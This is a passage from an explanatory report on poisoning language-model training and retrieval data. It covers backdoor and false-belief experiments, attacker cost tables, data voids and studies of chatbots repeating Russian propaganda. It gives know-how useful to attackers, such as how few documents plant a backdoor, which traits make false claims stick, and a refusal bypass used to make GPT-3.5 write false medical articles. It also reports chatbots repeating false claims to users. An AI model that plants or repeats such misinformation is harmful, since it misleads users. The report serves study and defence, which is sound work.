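Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o mini on about 300 pages for each kind of planted text. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of the pages, the phrase meant to trigger a backdoor in 6.7%, and strings of random characters in 1.2%. The claims presumably survived more often because a model that is told to paraphrase a page keeps what the page claims. Rewriting would raise the bill for the attacker in the bottom row of the table from $1,270 to about $1,940.

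### What the surviving comments do to a model

Graf and colleagues then trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on text with planted comments mixed in. The comments favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna, and made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the training tokens. The researchers then compared the probability each model assigned to a new sentence favouring, for example, Citroën with the probability it assigned to the same sentence with the names swapped. In an unbiased model, the version favouring the company the planted comments promoted would be more probable about 50% of the time. They repeated the test after post-training, which contained no planted text.

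The table gives the results for the largest model. The costs, which are not from the paper, are based on assumptions of 50 tokens and 5 cents per comment, a 4% survival rate and a corpus of 52 billion tokens, about what a model of this size was trained on.

| Planted share of tokens | Comments in the corpus | Cost of placing them | Attacker's company preferred before post-training | After post-training |
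|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $0 | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 10,400 | $13,000 | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 104,000 | $130,000 | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 1,040,000 | $1.3 million | 71.5% | 54.0% |

At the highest share, the planted comments shifted the model's preference by 19 points before post-training and by 2.6 points after it. The cheapest version cost $13,000, about a hundredth as much, and had nearly the same effect after post-training, 2.3 points.

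Post-training removed more of the effect in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, and the two largest kept less than 15%. If the pattern continues, a model hundreds of times larger might keep hardly any of it, but five small models are not enough evidence to conclude that. The post-training was also simpler than the kind used for commercial chatbots. The test measured probabilities, so it does not show whether a shift of 2 or 3 points would change any answer a user sees.

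If an attack's success depends on the planted share of the corpus, the costs would be far higher for a large commercial model. DeepSeek's V4 models were trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, so a share of 0.001% would take 6.4 million surviving comments. An attacker would have to spend $8 million to place about 160 million comments, and the October archive has fewer than half that many pages with comments. If success depends on the number of planted documents, the attack is much cheaper. In one experiment, about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, whatever the size of the corpus.

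### Real propaganda in Common Crawl

Graf and colleagues' comments never appeared on the live web. In an April 2026 audit, DFRLab looked for propaganda that real operations had published. By November 2025, Common Crawl had archived about 40,000 English-language articles from the Pravda network, up from 37 a year earlier. The network published articles much faster than Common Crawl archived them, so most had still not been collected.

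The 40,000 pages make up about one in every 54,000 in a single monthly archive. DFRLab argues that even this concentration "will almost certainly skew" future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. That may be right, particularly in languages with less text, but the audit could not test it because the training data of Llama 3.1 405B Base ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed. DFRLab chose the model because few developers release large models that have had no post-training, and it is now several generations old. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how many of the 40,000 pages get through the filters for newer models, and any developer that has heard of Pravda can block its address.

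In the tests on older propaganda, Llama could complete the RT article but nothing from the nearly 10,000 archived pages of Reliable Russian News, which suggests that the number of archived pages is a poor guide to what a model learns. The RT article repeated a well-known Kremlin falsehood about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. RT's audience may explain the difference, because other sites repeat popular articles, which gives a model more chances to memorise the wording. Press releases also tend to appear on many sites at once. If this explanation is right, an attacker would get more from a few texts that others copy than from thousands that nobody reads, and how persuasive an article is to human readers would matter after all.

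At *VEX-Bench*'s price for writing and the hosting cost assumed for DC Weekly, 10,000 articles would now cost about $190. If Meta's filters removed all of them, the operation would lose less than the price of a single article by a human journalist.

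## How many false documents it takes to change a model

Whether $190 worth of articles could change a model depends on what the attacker wants to change. Experimenters have tested three very different targets:

- A backdoor, such as writing gibberish whenever a prompt contains the attacker's trigger phrase.
- A false belief on an obscure matter, such as lead in one town's water. Only a few true pages contradict it, or none.
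- A false belief that contradicts a great deal of true text, such as the claim that lead in drinking water is harmless.

"Belief" here means a pattern in what a model writes: the model asserts a claim when asked about it and relies on that claim in other tasks. Instilling a belief may take far more documents than creating a backdoor.

### Backdoors

The best-known figure, 250 documents, comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most from a fixed amount of computing, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed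 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each corpus and trained every combination three times.

Each planted document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. To test a finished model, the researchers added the trigger phrase to 300 ordinary prompts and measured how much the perplexity of its output rose. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a rise of 50 meant the text had visibly broken down. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 planted documents, but the attack failed with 100.

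The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest models and 0.00016% of the corpus for the largest. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, and the attack worked just as well on them.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They planted it in a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the share of planted examples from 0.1% to 5%. Success depended on how many planted examples the model saw, and their share made little difference. The pattern also held when they further trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, a finished OpenAI model, on questions and answers. Between 50 and 90 planted examples produced a success rate above 80%, whether the whole dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. An equation they fitted to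 these results implies that the hundredfold increase in clean data raises the number needed by only about five examples.

One possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the dilution. Another is that the trigger phrase appears nowhere else, so no amount of clean text trains the model to follow it with anything other than gibberish.

If the number of false documents needed is constant, the attacker's cost doesn't grow with the corpus. DeepSeek's V4 models were trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, about 123 times as many as the largest models in the experiment. If an attacker needed the same share of the corpus instead of the same number of documents, 250 documents would become about 31,000. At the previous section's price of roughly $1.27 for each comment that reaches the corpus, that would cost $39,000 instead of $320. The gap would remain at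 a higher price, but both sums are probably too low because the planted documents were much longer than comments and consisted largely of gibberish, which filters and rewriting are good at removing.

The figure of 250 documents may not hold for other models or behaviours. The corpora in the experiment ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, a factor of 43, and DeepSeek's corpus is larger than the largest of them by more than that factor. Commercial developers also often train small models on far more than 40 tokens per parameter, the most that Souly and colleagues tried. Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and the researchers leave open whether more complicated behaviour, such as harmful actions by an AI agent in particular circumstances, would take more documents.

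### Competition from true text

A false belief differs from a backdoor because other training documents discuss the same subject. A model trained on 250 articles claiming that lead in water is harmless is also trained on a huge number of pages about lead poisoning, and each of those pushes its predictions the other way.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, measured this competition directly. They paired each of 52 well-established facts with a plausible falsehood, such as that the tiger, not the cheetah, is the fastest animal. They then continued training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters only on statements of these facts and falsehoods, written in styles such as those of news, forum posts and encyclopedias.

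| Share of the statements that were false | Answers that gave the falsehood |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, and about 64% at most |

Even when half the statements were false, the falsehood appeared in only about three answers in ten. The models had presumably learned the truth in their original training, so their training text as a whole contained more true statements than false ones.

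If the ratio of nine false statements to one true one held across a whole corpus, an attacker who wanted to overturn a fact found in a million documents would have to insert nine million false ones. At $1.27 each, placing them would cost about $11 million. This is a crude extrapolation from small models trained on a very narrow range of text, but it shows how different the cost is when false documents have to outnumber true ones.

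Churina and colleagues found that concrete, frequently mentioned facts shifted more than specialised ones, although competition from true text should have protected them better. But all the facts they tested were general knowledge or textbook material, so even the specialised ones were not as obscure as, for example, facts about one town's water supply.

The share of planted text in the training data may also matter for beliefs. When Graf and colleagues planted comments favouring one company over another, they kept the share constant across five model sizes. The largest model was therefore trained on 20 times as many planted comments as the smallest, yet its preferences before post-training shifted by about the same amount. If only the number mattered, the largest model's preferences should have shifted further. But the comments may already have had their full effect on the smallest model,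 particularly at the higher shares.

True text seems to give weaker protection in retrieval, where a chatbot reads only a few pages. In *MIRAGE* (2025), a study of planted documents in retrieval systems, a single planted document succeeded 78% of the time against one correct document and 63% against five.

### Planting beliefs in a finished model

Safety researchers sometimes plant false beliefs in models, for instance to see how a model behaves when it mistakes a test for real use. Their experiments give the most detailed figures on how many documents it takes to instill a belief.

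Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a Meta model that had already been through post-training. For each claim, a language model described in detail a world in which the claim was true, then wrote and revised news articles, academic papers, textbook passages and other documents set in that world. The researchers sorted the claims by plausibility, from claims about events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries, to claims that contradict basic science, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square.

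The team tried 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. By 10,000 documents, the model reliably asserted the more plausible falsehoods. Belief in the least plausible ones kept increasing up to 40,000 documents.

To test how firm the beliefs were, Slocum and colleagues told the model that someone had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from common sense. They also had another model argue against it over four turns. The model kept most of the plausible false beliefs through both tests. Giving a second model, Qwen3-32B, more time to reason did not help it recover the truth either. But beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were brittle. The model trained on the false law of gravity applied it in physics problems, then identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that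 stated it. On most tests, how likely the model had considered a false claim before training accounted for about 60% of the variation in success between claims.

Some of the other findings would be useful to an attacker. Attributing the claims to famous institutions, invented ones or nobody at all made no difference. Stating the claim directly and keeping the documents consistent with one another helped. A model trained on many kinds of document was also more likely to apply the claim to related questions than one trained on paraphrases of a single text. At 2025 prices, a full set of 40,000 documents cost about $80 with one commercial model and $16 with a smaller one, or at most a fifth of a cent per document.

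The number of documents is a much less certain guide to poisoning the web, because Slocum and colleagues gave them to the model in concentrated form. Half the text in this extra training concerned a single false claim, and no further training followed. In a corpus of 32 trillion tokens, 10,000 such documents would supply one token in 6.4 million, and post-training would follow. Larger models may be easier to poison, since the method became more effective as the models grew, but the experiment does not show how much this would offset the dilution.

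In a later study, *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to believe any claim placed in its instructions. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about 40 false claims, each preceded by the claim itself, and tested it on 80 other claims that were not in the training data. Before this training, the model acted on a claim in its instructions, without mentioning the instructions as its source, 8% of the time. The rate was 21% after training with one document per claim, 28% with 100, and 32% with 500. (The paper's text assigns the 8% to one document per claim, but its table gives that figure for the model before training.) These rates measure how far a habit of accepting claims spreads to new ones, so they can't be used to estimate how many articles about the town's water an attacker would need to write.

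Sutradhar and Roger used 10,000 documents to plant each individual claim. This training made the model worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones. A developer might notice this damage, but the documents may not cause it when diluted in a large corpus.

### Repeating a claim without relying on it

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) obtained an effect from far fewer documents, using misinformation that people had actually shared. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts falsely claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had reported legal action against 183 people and had charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires.

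The researchers further trained a Qwen3.5 model on 256,000 tokens of text, including 100 short passages from such posts. They then asked it for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. It presented arson arrests as fact in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text and 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts. Only 7 of the 15 included the false figure of 183, so a developer who searched the answers for it would have missed the other 8.

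The hundred passages made up 1.76% of the text, about 11,000 times the planted share in the largest run by Souly and colleagues. Across three training runs, the number of false answers ranged from 2 to 8 out of 12. The experiment suggests that a model can learn an obscure false claim from few documents when they make up a large share of its training text. It does not show how many would be needed in a normal corpus.

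Tian and Rizoiu also tested facts that every model had already learned. They gave eight models, the largest with 48 billion parameters, 1,000 false statements per fact, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". On direct tests, the models then preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. The researchers used a game to test whether the models also relied on the false fact. In the game, a simple program has to pick a country's capital from eight cities, using only the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions. Each question asks whether the capital is one of four named cities.

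The program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on matching true statements. So 1,000 statements were enough to change what the models repeated, but mostly not how they used the information. All eight models also became less accurate at the game. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell from 88.1% to 61.7%, largely because the program picked cities that were neither the true capital nor the planted one.

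### False medical articles in pretraining

In these belief experiments, researchers added the false text after a model's original training. An attack through the web would mix it into the pretraining data. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated such an attack on The Pile, a widely used open corpus, in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*.

Alber and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 50,000 false medical articles, averaging 600 tokens each, for less than $100. They bypassed its refusals by telling it the articles would help to fight misinformation. They trained models with 1.3 billion and 4 billion parameters on mixtures of real and false text. They then gave the models opening text about treatments, risks and side effects to continue, and had people judge whether the continuations could harm a patient.

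Replacing 0.001% of a 4-billion-parameter model's training tokens with false text caused a statistically significant increase in harmful passages. The model was trained on 104.7 billion tokens, so the false text came to about a million tokens, or some 1,700 articles. At the price the researchers paid, those articles would have cost less than $4. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so a developer relying on those tests would not have noticed the poisoning.

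False medical claims in The Pile have to compete with a large collection of biomedical papers. 1,700 articles probably still made a difference because the test was less demanding. Alber and colleagues tested whether harmful statements had become more common, while Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model had adopted a falsehood in place of the truth. A model can make harmful statements somewhat more often and still give the right answer most of the time, though its wrong answers can still harm patients.

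The experiment does not show whether the share or the number of articles matters. The difference is large, because 0.001% of a 32-trillion-token corpus would be about 530,000 articles.

Alber and colleagues also built a check for a model's answers. GPT-4 breaks an answer into simple medical relationships, such as which disease a drug treats. A program then looks for each relationship in a knowledge graph, a database of 416,302 relationships among 21,706 medical concepts, and flags any it cannot match. The check caught 91.9% of harmful content, but about one in five of the passages it flagged was harmless. It does not keep false articles out of a corpus, and few subjects outside medicine have the kind of database it needs.

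### What later training removes

A planted behaviour is of little use to an attacker if it disappears before the public uses the model. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Training on German questions with English answers weakened it much faster. A hundred such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in Pythia.

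But those examples taught the exact opposite of the planted behaviour, and a developer cannot write them without knowing what the attacker planted. Souly and colleagues describe mixed results from earlier research on backdoors. In one study, gibberish backdoors survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, but most backdoors that unlocked harmful answers did not. In another, backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models, but the researchers had planted them after pretraining.

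The evidence on beliefs is also mixed. Post-training removed most of the preference for particular companies that Graf and colleagues had planted, especially in their larger models. Alber and colleagues trained a poisoned model on 16,407 medical questions and answers, ten times over, but this did not significantly reduce its harmful output. Neither telling a poisoned model to follow the best medical evidence nor giving it relevant research abstracts helped. Their models had never learned to follow instructions, so the same measures might work better on a commercial chatbot.

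Tian and Rizoiu's results suggest that the content of the later training matters more than the amount. After further training on text that did not mention the countries, the models gave the false capitals in 146 of 165 answers, up from 121. After further training on true statements about the same countries, the models again preferred the right capital in nearly every direct test.

The correction did not always repair the models' performance in the game. When false statements had replaced the true ones in the earlier training, accuracy after correction was 10.8%, no better than guessing, compared with 88.4% for models that had never seen the falsehoods. When the earlier training had included both the false and the true statements, accuracy was 82.7%. This second case is closer to an attack through the web, because someone who posts false articles cannot delete everyone else's. Correction may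 therefore work fairly well against such an attack if the developer finds out which claim needs correcting.

### Documents and costs for each target

The table applies *VEX-Bench*'s price of 1.45 cents per document to the numbers from these experiments. It counts only the documents that reach the model. If only 4% survived, an attacker would have to write 25 times as many, and placing them would cost more than writing them. The last column is a judgement about models that train on tens of trillions of tokens and then go through post-training.

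| Target | Documents needed in experiments | Writing cost | Confidence that the number holds for the largest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A backdoor that produces gibberish | 250 | $4 | Medium before post-training, because the number stayed constant across a 43-fold range of corpus sizes; low afterwards |
| A false belief on an obscure or plausible matter | 2,000 to 10,000, in concentrated form | $29 to $145 | Low to medium: larger models learn planted claims more readily, but dilution could raise the number |
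| More frequent errors on a well-documented matter | About 1,700 | $25 | Low: if the share is what counts, the number is about 530,000 and the cost $7,700 |
| A firm false belief that contradicts much true text | More than 10,000 in concentrated form, and the belief is still brittle | More than $145 | Very low: the number probably grows with the amount of true text |

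## Why false claims cost least where little true text exists

An attacker can do little about the amount of true text that contradicts a claim, but can choose which claim to make. False claims cost least in data voids, which are subjects with so little reliable text that a few false pages make up most of what anyone can find. Golebiewski and boyd first described data voids in search engines. Their definition, as *Datavoidant* (2022) gives it, also requires that many people want information on the subject. An attacker gains nothing from false pages on a subject nobody asks about, even if they cost little to produce.

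### The price of a share

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 50 reliable pages about the town's water and 5 million about lead poisoning. If a topic has T true pages, an attacker needs to add T·x/(1 − x) false pages to make them a share x of the total. The table uses the earlier price of about $1.27 for each comment that reaches the corpus.

| False share of the pages | Cost with 50 true pages | Cost with 5 million true pages |
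|---|---|---|
| 10% | $8 | $710,000 |
| 50% | $64 | $6.4 million |
| 90% | $570 | $57 million |

Producing the same share of false text costs 100,000 times as much on the larger subject. But the middle column is probably too low for training, because a model may learn nothing from 50 pages among billions. If it needs 2,000 false documents to learn a claim, which is the low end of the range Slocum and colleagues found, the attack on the town costs about $2,500. Those documents would make up nearly 98% of the text about the town's water. Making half the text on the larger subject false would still cost 2,500 times as much.

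One page can be enough to affect the answers of a chatbot that retrieves text from the web. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) set up 56 data voids, published one page for each, and questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The page's content or a link to it appeared in 31% of the answers. Only 26.8% of the content the chatbots cited or used came with a warning.

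Most of the cost of such an attack is for visibility. The rate was 42.3% for pages on established sites and on new sites that the researchers had submitted to search engines by hand. If the researchers tested all three levels of visibility equally often, the rate was about 8% for new sites left for search engines to find. Established domains are scarcer and cost more than new ones, so an attacker still has to pay for placement even when there is no true text to compete with.

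Competition from clean documents makes retrieval attacks harder. In Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well*, search agents gave the attacker's answer to about 80% of queries in controlled tests, compared with nearly 25% when the collection also held more than 100,000 clean documents.

### Where voids come from

Guerra and colleagues use five kinds of data void from Golebiewski and boyd. Some voids appear when news breaks and people search before reporters have established the facts. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's false claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

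An attacker can also invent a term that no true text covers. In *Or How I Learned To Poison The LLM Supply Chain*, Stoner made up a world championship for the card game 6 Nimmt!, along with a quotation that took about thirty seconds to write. Because the championship did not exist, no true page contradicted the claim, and several leading models repeated the invented title.

The other three kinds depend on how people phrase their searches. People may still search for an old term that reliable writers have stopped using. Two phrases for the same subject may lead to different sets of pages, as "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" did in 2018. A question may contain a premise so strange or offensive that few reliable pages address it directly.

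Many voids are temporary. *How to Detect Information Voids Using Longitudinal Data from Social Media* (2026) defines them as periods when little or no reliable information is available, and measures them during the rollout of COVID-19 vaccines in six European countries. Misinformation was more common during the voids, but this correlation doesn't show that the voids caused it.

### The dispute over Russian claims

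Researchers have argued about data voids mainly in connection with chatbots that repeat Russian propaganda. The best-known figure comes from *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network, using three prompts for each claim. One prompt asked about the claim neutrally, one assumed it was true, and one tried to get the chatbot to produce misinformation, in some cases with instructions for getting around its safeguards.

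Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% refuted it and 18.22% did neither. NewsGuard concluded that Pravda was deliberately flooding search results and web crawlers to infiltrate the material chatbots retrieve. It cited the audit as support for the American Sunlight Project's warning about grooming.

The audit does not show that Pravda caused all these answers. Only 56 of the 450 answers linked to a Pravda article containing a false claim, so at least 95 of the 151 that repeated a claim did not, although two of the chatbots never cite sources. Since Pravda only republishes other outlets' material, the chatbots could have found the same claims elsewhere.

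Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, ran a different test on 22 April 2025. They put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, asking each question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) linked to Pravda. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. The links depended heavily on the type of question:

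| Type of question | Example | Answers | Answers linking to Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three on widely debunked claims | Whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine | 96 | 0 |
| Five from NewsGuard's audit | Whether Ukraine's Azov battalion burned an effigy of Trump | 160 | 14 |
| Five on details found only in Pravda stories | Whether the Pentagon supervises 13 weapons laboratories in Armenia | 160 | 20 |

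Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced links for all types of questions. The links appeared only for obscure claims, so the researchers attribute them to gaps in reliable coverage.

Much of the difference between 34% and 5% comes from how the researchers asked the questions and scored the answers. One of NewsGuard's prompts asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. There was no ban, but six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact, often citing Pravda. Alyukov and colleagues instead asked whether Zelensky had banned it, and none of the 32 answers linked to Pravda. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a warning to be cautious, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim.

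Timing may also have affected the results. NewsGuard's report refuted several of the claims that Alyukov and colleagues tested, and it had been online for nearly seven weeks by 22 April, so it may have helped to fill the voids it had exposed.

Data voids explain the links to Pravda better than they explain the false answers. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 links. Gemini never linked to Pravda, but it produced 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. It may have found the claims on other sites or repeated them from the question.

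A void also doesn't rule out grooming. Lawfare describes both chatbots that pick up laundered stories by accident and deliberate attempts to corrupt them. Alyukov and colleagues reply that an operation aimed at voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered it. That is a reasonable argument about Pravda's intentions, but a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids without aiming at any, and the articles cost the same whether or not it targets voids.

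### Questions chosen from known voids

The Global Disinformation Index, a British non-profit, questioned Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover (*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, 2026). Each model gave 128 answers on contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%.

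Repeating a claim can be harmless if the answer includes the claim's source and whether anyone has confirmed it. When Claude repeated a claim, it presented it as true in 28% of answers and flagged or contradicted it in 60%. Mistral did so in 48% and 20%, respectively. Answers that presented a claim as true made up about 20% of Claude's 128 answers and 34% of Mistral's 128.

One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. According to the Index it had not, but Russian state media had reported that it had. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Ministry of Defense and added that it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral's eight answers ranged from saying there was no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact.

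The Index then tested a remedy on Claude by excluding 191 sites from its searches. This cut the number of answers whose search results included those sites from 30 of 34 to one. But 10 answers agreed with the claim in one condition and 13 in the other, a difference too small to mean anything. A larger test might find an effect. This one most likely found none because other sites carried the same claims, as NewsGuard had predicted would happen if chatbots blocked Pravda.

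In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published a larger study, *GEO for Geopolitics*, by Miller, Perry and Devine. "GEO" stands for generative engine optimization, which means publishing content designed to make chatbots mention or recommend something. The study examined material from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a supposed human rights group that is now under EU and American sanctions. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary force, founded the group. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that the researchers put 50 claims from ten of the group's articles to five models in English, German and French. One claim was that Ukraine was using dead soldiers' bodies in meat products.

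In *AI Manipulation*, Miller (2026) reports that 16.6% of 3,000 answers served the operation's purpose by endorsing a claim, repeating it uncritically or treating it as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions. About 52% rejected or debunked the claim.

The models included GPT-4.1 Mini and Mistral Small 3.2, which are less capable than the models most people now use. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that its model had been available only to developers and had since been retired. The flyingpenguin blog post *Haversack of RAG* also objects that the researchers asked leading questions, and it disputes some of the evidence that the group designed its pages for AI. Miller reports that 98% of the pages set no limit on how much text AI crawlers could extract, but the post traces this setting to a standard WordPress plugin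 and reports finding it on Demos's own website.

The four studies measured different things, so their headline figures do not belong on one scale:

| Study | Questions | Answers | Main result | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 false claims, two-thirds of the prompts leading or malicious | 450 | 34% | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 yes-or-no questions | 416 | 5% | Confirming the claim |
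| Miller and colleagues | 50 lurid claims from one group | 3,000 | 17% | Endorsing the claim or treating it as legitimate |
| Global Disinformation Index | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 256 | 20% and 34% | Presenting the claim as true |

None of these percentages measures how often an ordinary user receives a false answer. That depends on how often people ask about subjects on which little true text exists, and AI companies have not published that data.

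### Language

A subject that is well covered in one language can have little true text in another. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, analysed 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of their answers in Russian, 9.8% of those in English and 4.0% of those in Latvian.

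Far less text exists in Latvian than in Russian, so the total amount of text in a language cannot explain this pattern. Who writes about the subject in that language matters more. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) points out that most Russian-language web text comes from inside Russia and is subject to its laws. Someone who asks about Latvian politics in Russian may therefore be asking where little true text exists, even though Russian text is plentiful. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources, and citations of hostile sources did not increase before the election.

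Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* found a similar difference in September 2026. Russian state or state-linked media appeared in the search results for 14 of 98 answers in Russian and for none of the matching answers in English. A site's presence in the results does not prove that the model read it.

### From retrieval to training

Nearly all of this evidence concerns retrieval. None of the studies shows that a false claim reached a model through its training corpus. Some of the answers without links may have come from training, and flyingpenguin criticises Demos for not checking this. But the models in the Demos study cited the group's material through 437 different links, so retrieval must have supplied at least some of it. Asking the same questions with web search turned off would help separate the effects of training and retrieval.

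Policy Genome ran some of its tests without web search. In two of three rounds, Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Plus correctly confirmed in Russian that Romania had annulled the first round of its 2024 presidential election, but denied it in English and Romanian. The model had evidently learned about the annulment in some form, but could not use that knowledge reliably in every language. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026), which tested models adapted for post-Soviet languages on Russian disinformation, likewise concluded that the corpus's composition and language coverage mattered more than a model's nominal cultural origin. Voids in particular languages can therefore affect training, though neither result shows that anyone has exploited one this way.

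The retrieval figures probably exaggerate how easy it would be to get a model to learn a false claim in training, because a page that dominates a chatbot's search results may still have no effect on a model trained on it. Gaps in coverage of breaking news also tend to fill before a developer collects the next corpus, so the corpus includes the corrections too. For example, a page about Talarico from 20 October 2026 would appear in the training data alongside everything that journalists later wrote about the fake.

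The data voids that matter most for training are subjects that remain little covered, such as a small town's water supply, a village few reporters visit, or a national controversy hardly anyone covers in a particular language. A false page on such a subject may stay online for years without competition. Pravda's pages have reached Common Crawl, but nobody has shown whether they changed any model's answers about such a subject.

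Blocking propaganda sites may also remove fewer false claims than it seems to. TildeOpen's developers filter such sites out of their training data, including the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions. But if other sites carry the same claims, as they probably did in the Global Disinformation Index's test, a corpus can still contain those claims after every page from the blocked sites is removed.

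### Filling the void

Defenders can respond by publishing more true text. Suppose the attacker has spent $64 to match the 50 true pages about the town's water with 50 false ones. To reduce the false share from half to 10%, defenders would have to add 400 true pages. These would cost $200,000 at $500 an article, the invented price used earlier for a human writer. If an AI system could write and check them at *VEX-Bench*'s average prices, they would cost about $77, even if writing and checking were separate steps. The estimates differ by a factor of 2,600, so the cost of this defence depends mostly on whether an AI system can establish the facts without somebody visiting the town.

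Publishing 400 pages would also be a clumsy way to do it, because many would repeat one another and developers remove duplicates. For retrieval, one clear page from the water company would probably do more good, because the company already has the kind of established website that an attacker has to pay for. That page might still not be enough, because planted documents in *MIRAGE* often succeeded even against several correct ones.

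A bigger difficulty is that the attacker chooses the subject. Defenders who publish accurate text about lead in one town's water may next face a false claim about arsenic in another's, and they cannot refute every possible claim in advance. Publishing general records is a better use of their effort. If a water company regularly publishes its test results for every town and every common contaminant, it answers thousands of possible false claims at once, mostly with data it already has.

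Complete records also help in checking claims about events that never happened. Journalists seldom report that a village has not changed hands, so there may be no text stating the truth. But one of Mistral's eight answers cited the absence of Volnoye from the recent Russian gains listed by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group that tracks the fighting. That absence is evidence because the Institute regularly reports such gains.

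A good record may still not reach a model through training, because a quality filter could reject a table of test results, as it could the bus timetable described earlier, and accept a fluent false article. A water company that wants to influence future models should publish a few paragraphs of ordinary prose with the table.

It is less clear who would fill a data void when there is no organisation, such as a water company, to do it. The paper on Datavoidant, an AI system for addressing political data voids on social media, describes journalists' efforts to deal with voids before anyone exploits them. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search companies work with reputable news organisations to the same end, and call for more support for journalism and academic research. But the Forum on Information and Democracy (2026) warns that AI is disrupting the economic conditions that sustain media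 production. Public broadcasters are another possibility, since some already publish in languages that commercial media neglect. In March 2025, however, the Trump administration cut funding for the American agency that oversees Radio Liberty and Voice of America, as Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* (2025) reported.

For retrieval, a cheaper option is to warn users that reliable information is scarce. Search engines already show warning banners for some queries that lead to data voids, though inconsistently, and Alyukov and colleagues propose passing these warnings on to chatbots. Claude's answer about Volnoye included a similar warning without any banner, because the model had access to the reports' sources, which were all Russian state media. Giving such a warning would be harder for a model that learned the claim in training,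 because it usually cannot identify which pages the claim came from or how few there were.

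## What it costs to check whether a document is true

Anyone who wants to know whether the article about the town's water is true has to do work that its author could skip:

1. Pick out the claims. The amount of lead, the date of the test and the words of a quoted official can each be right or wrong.
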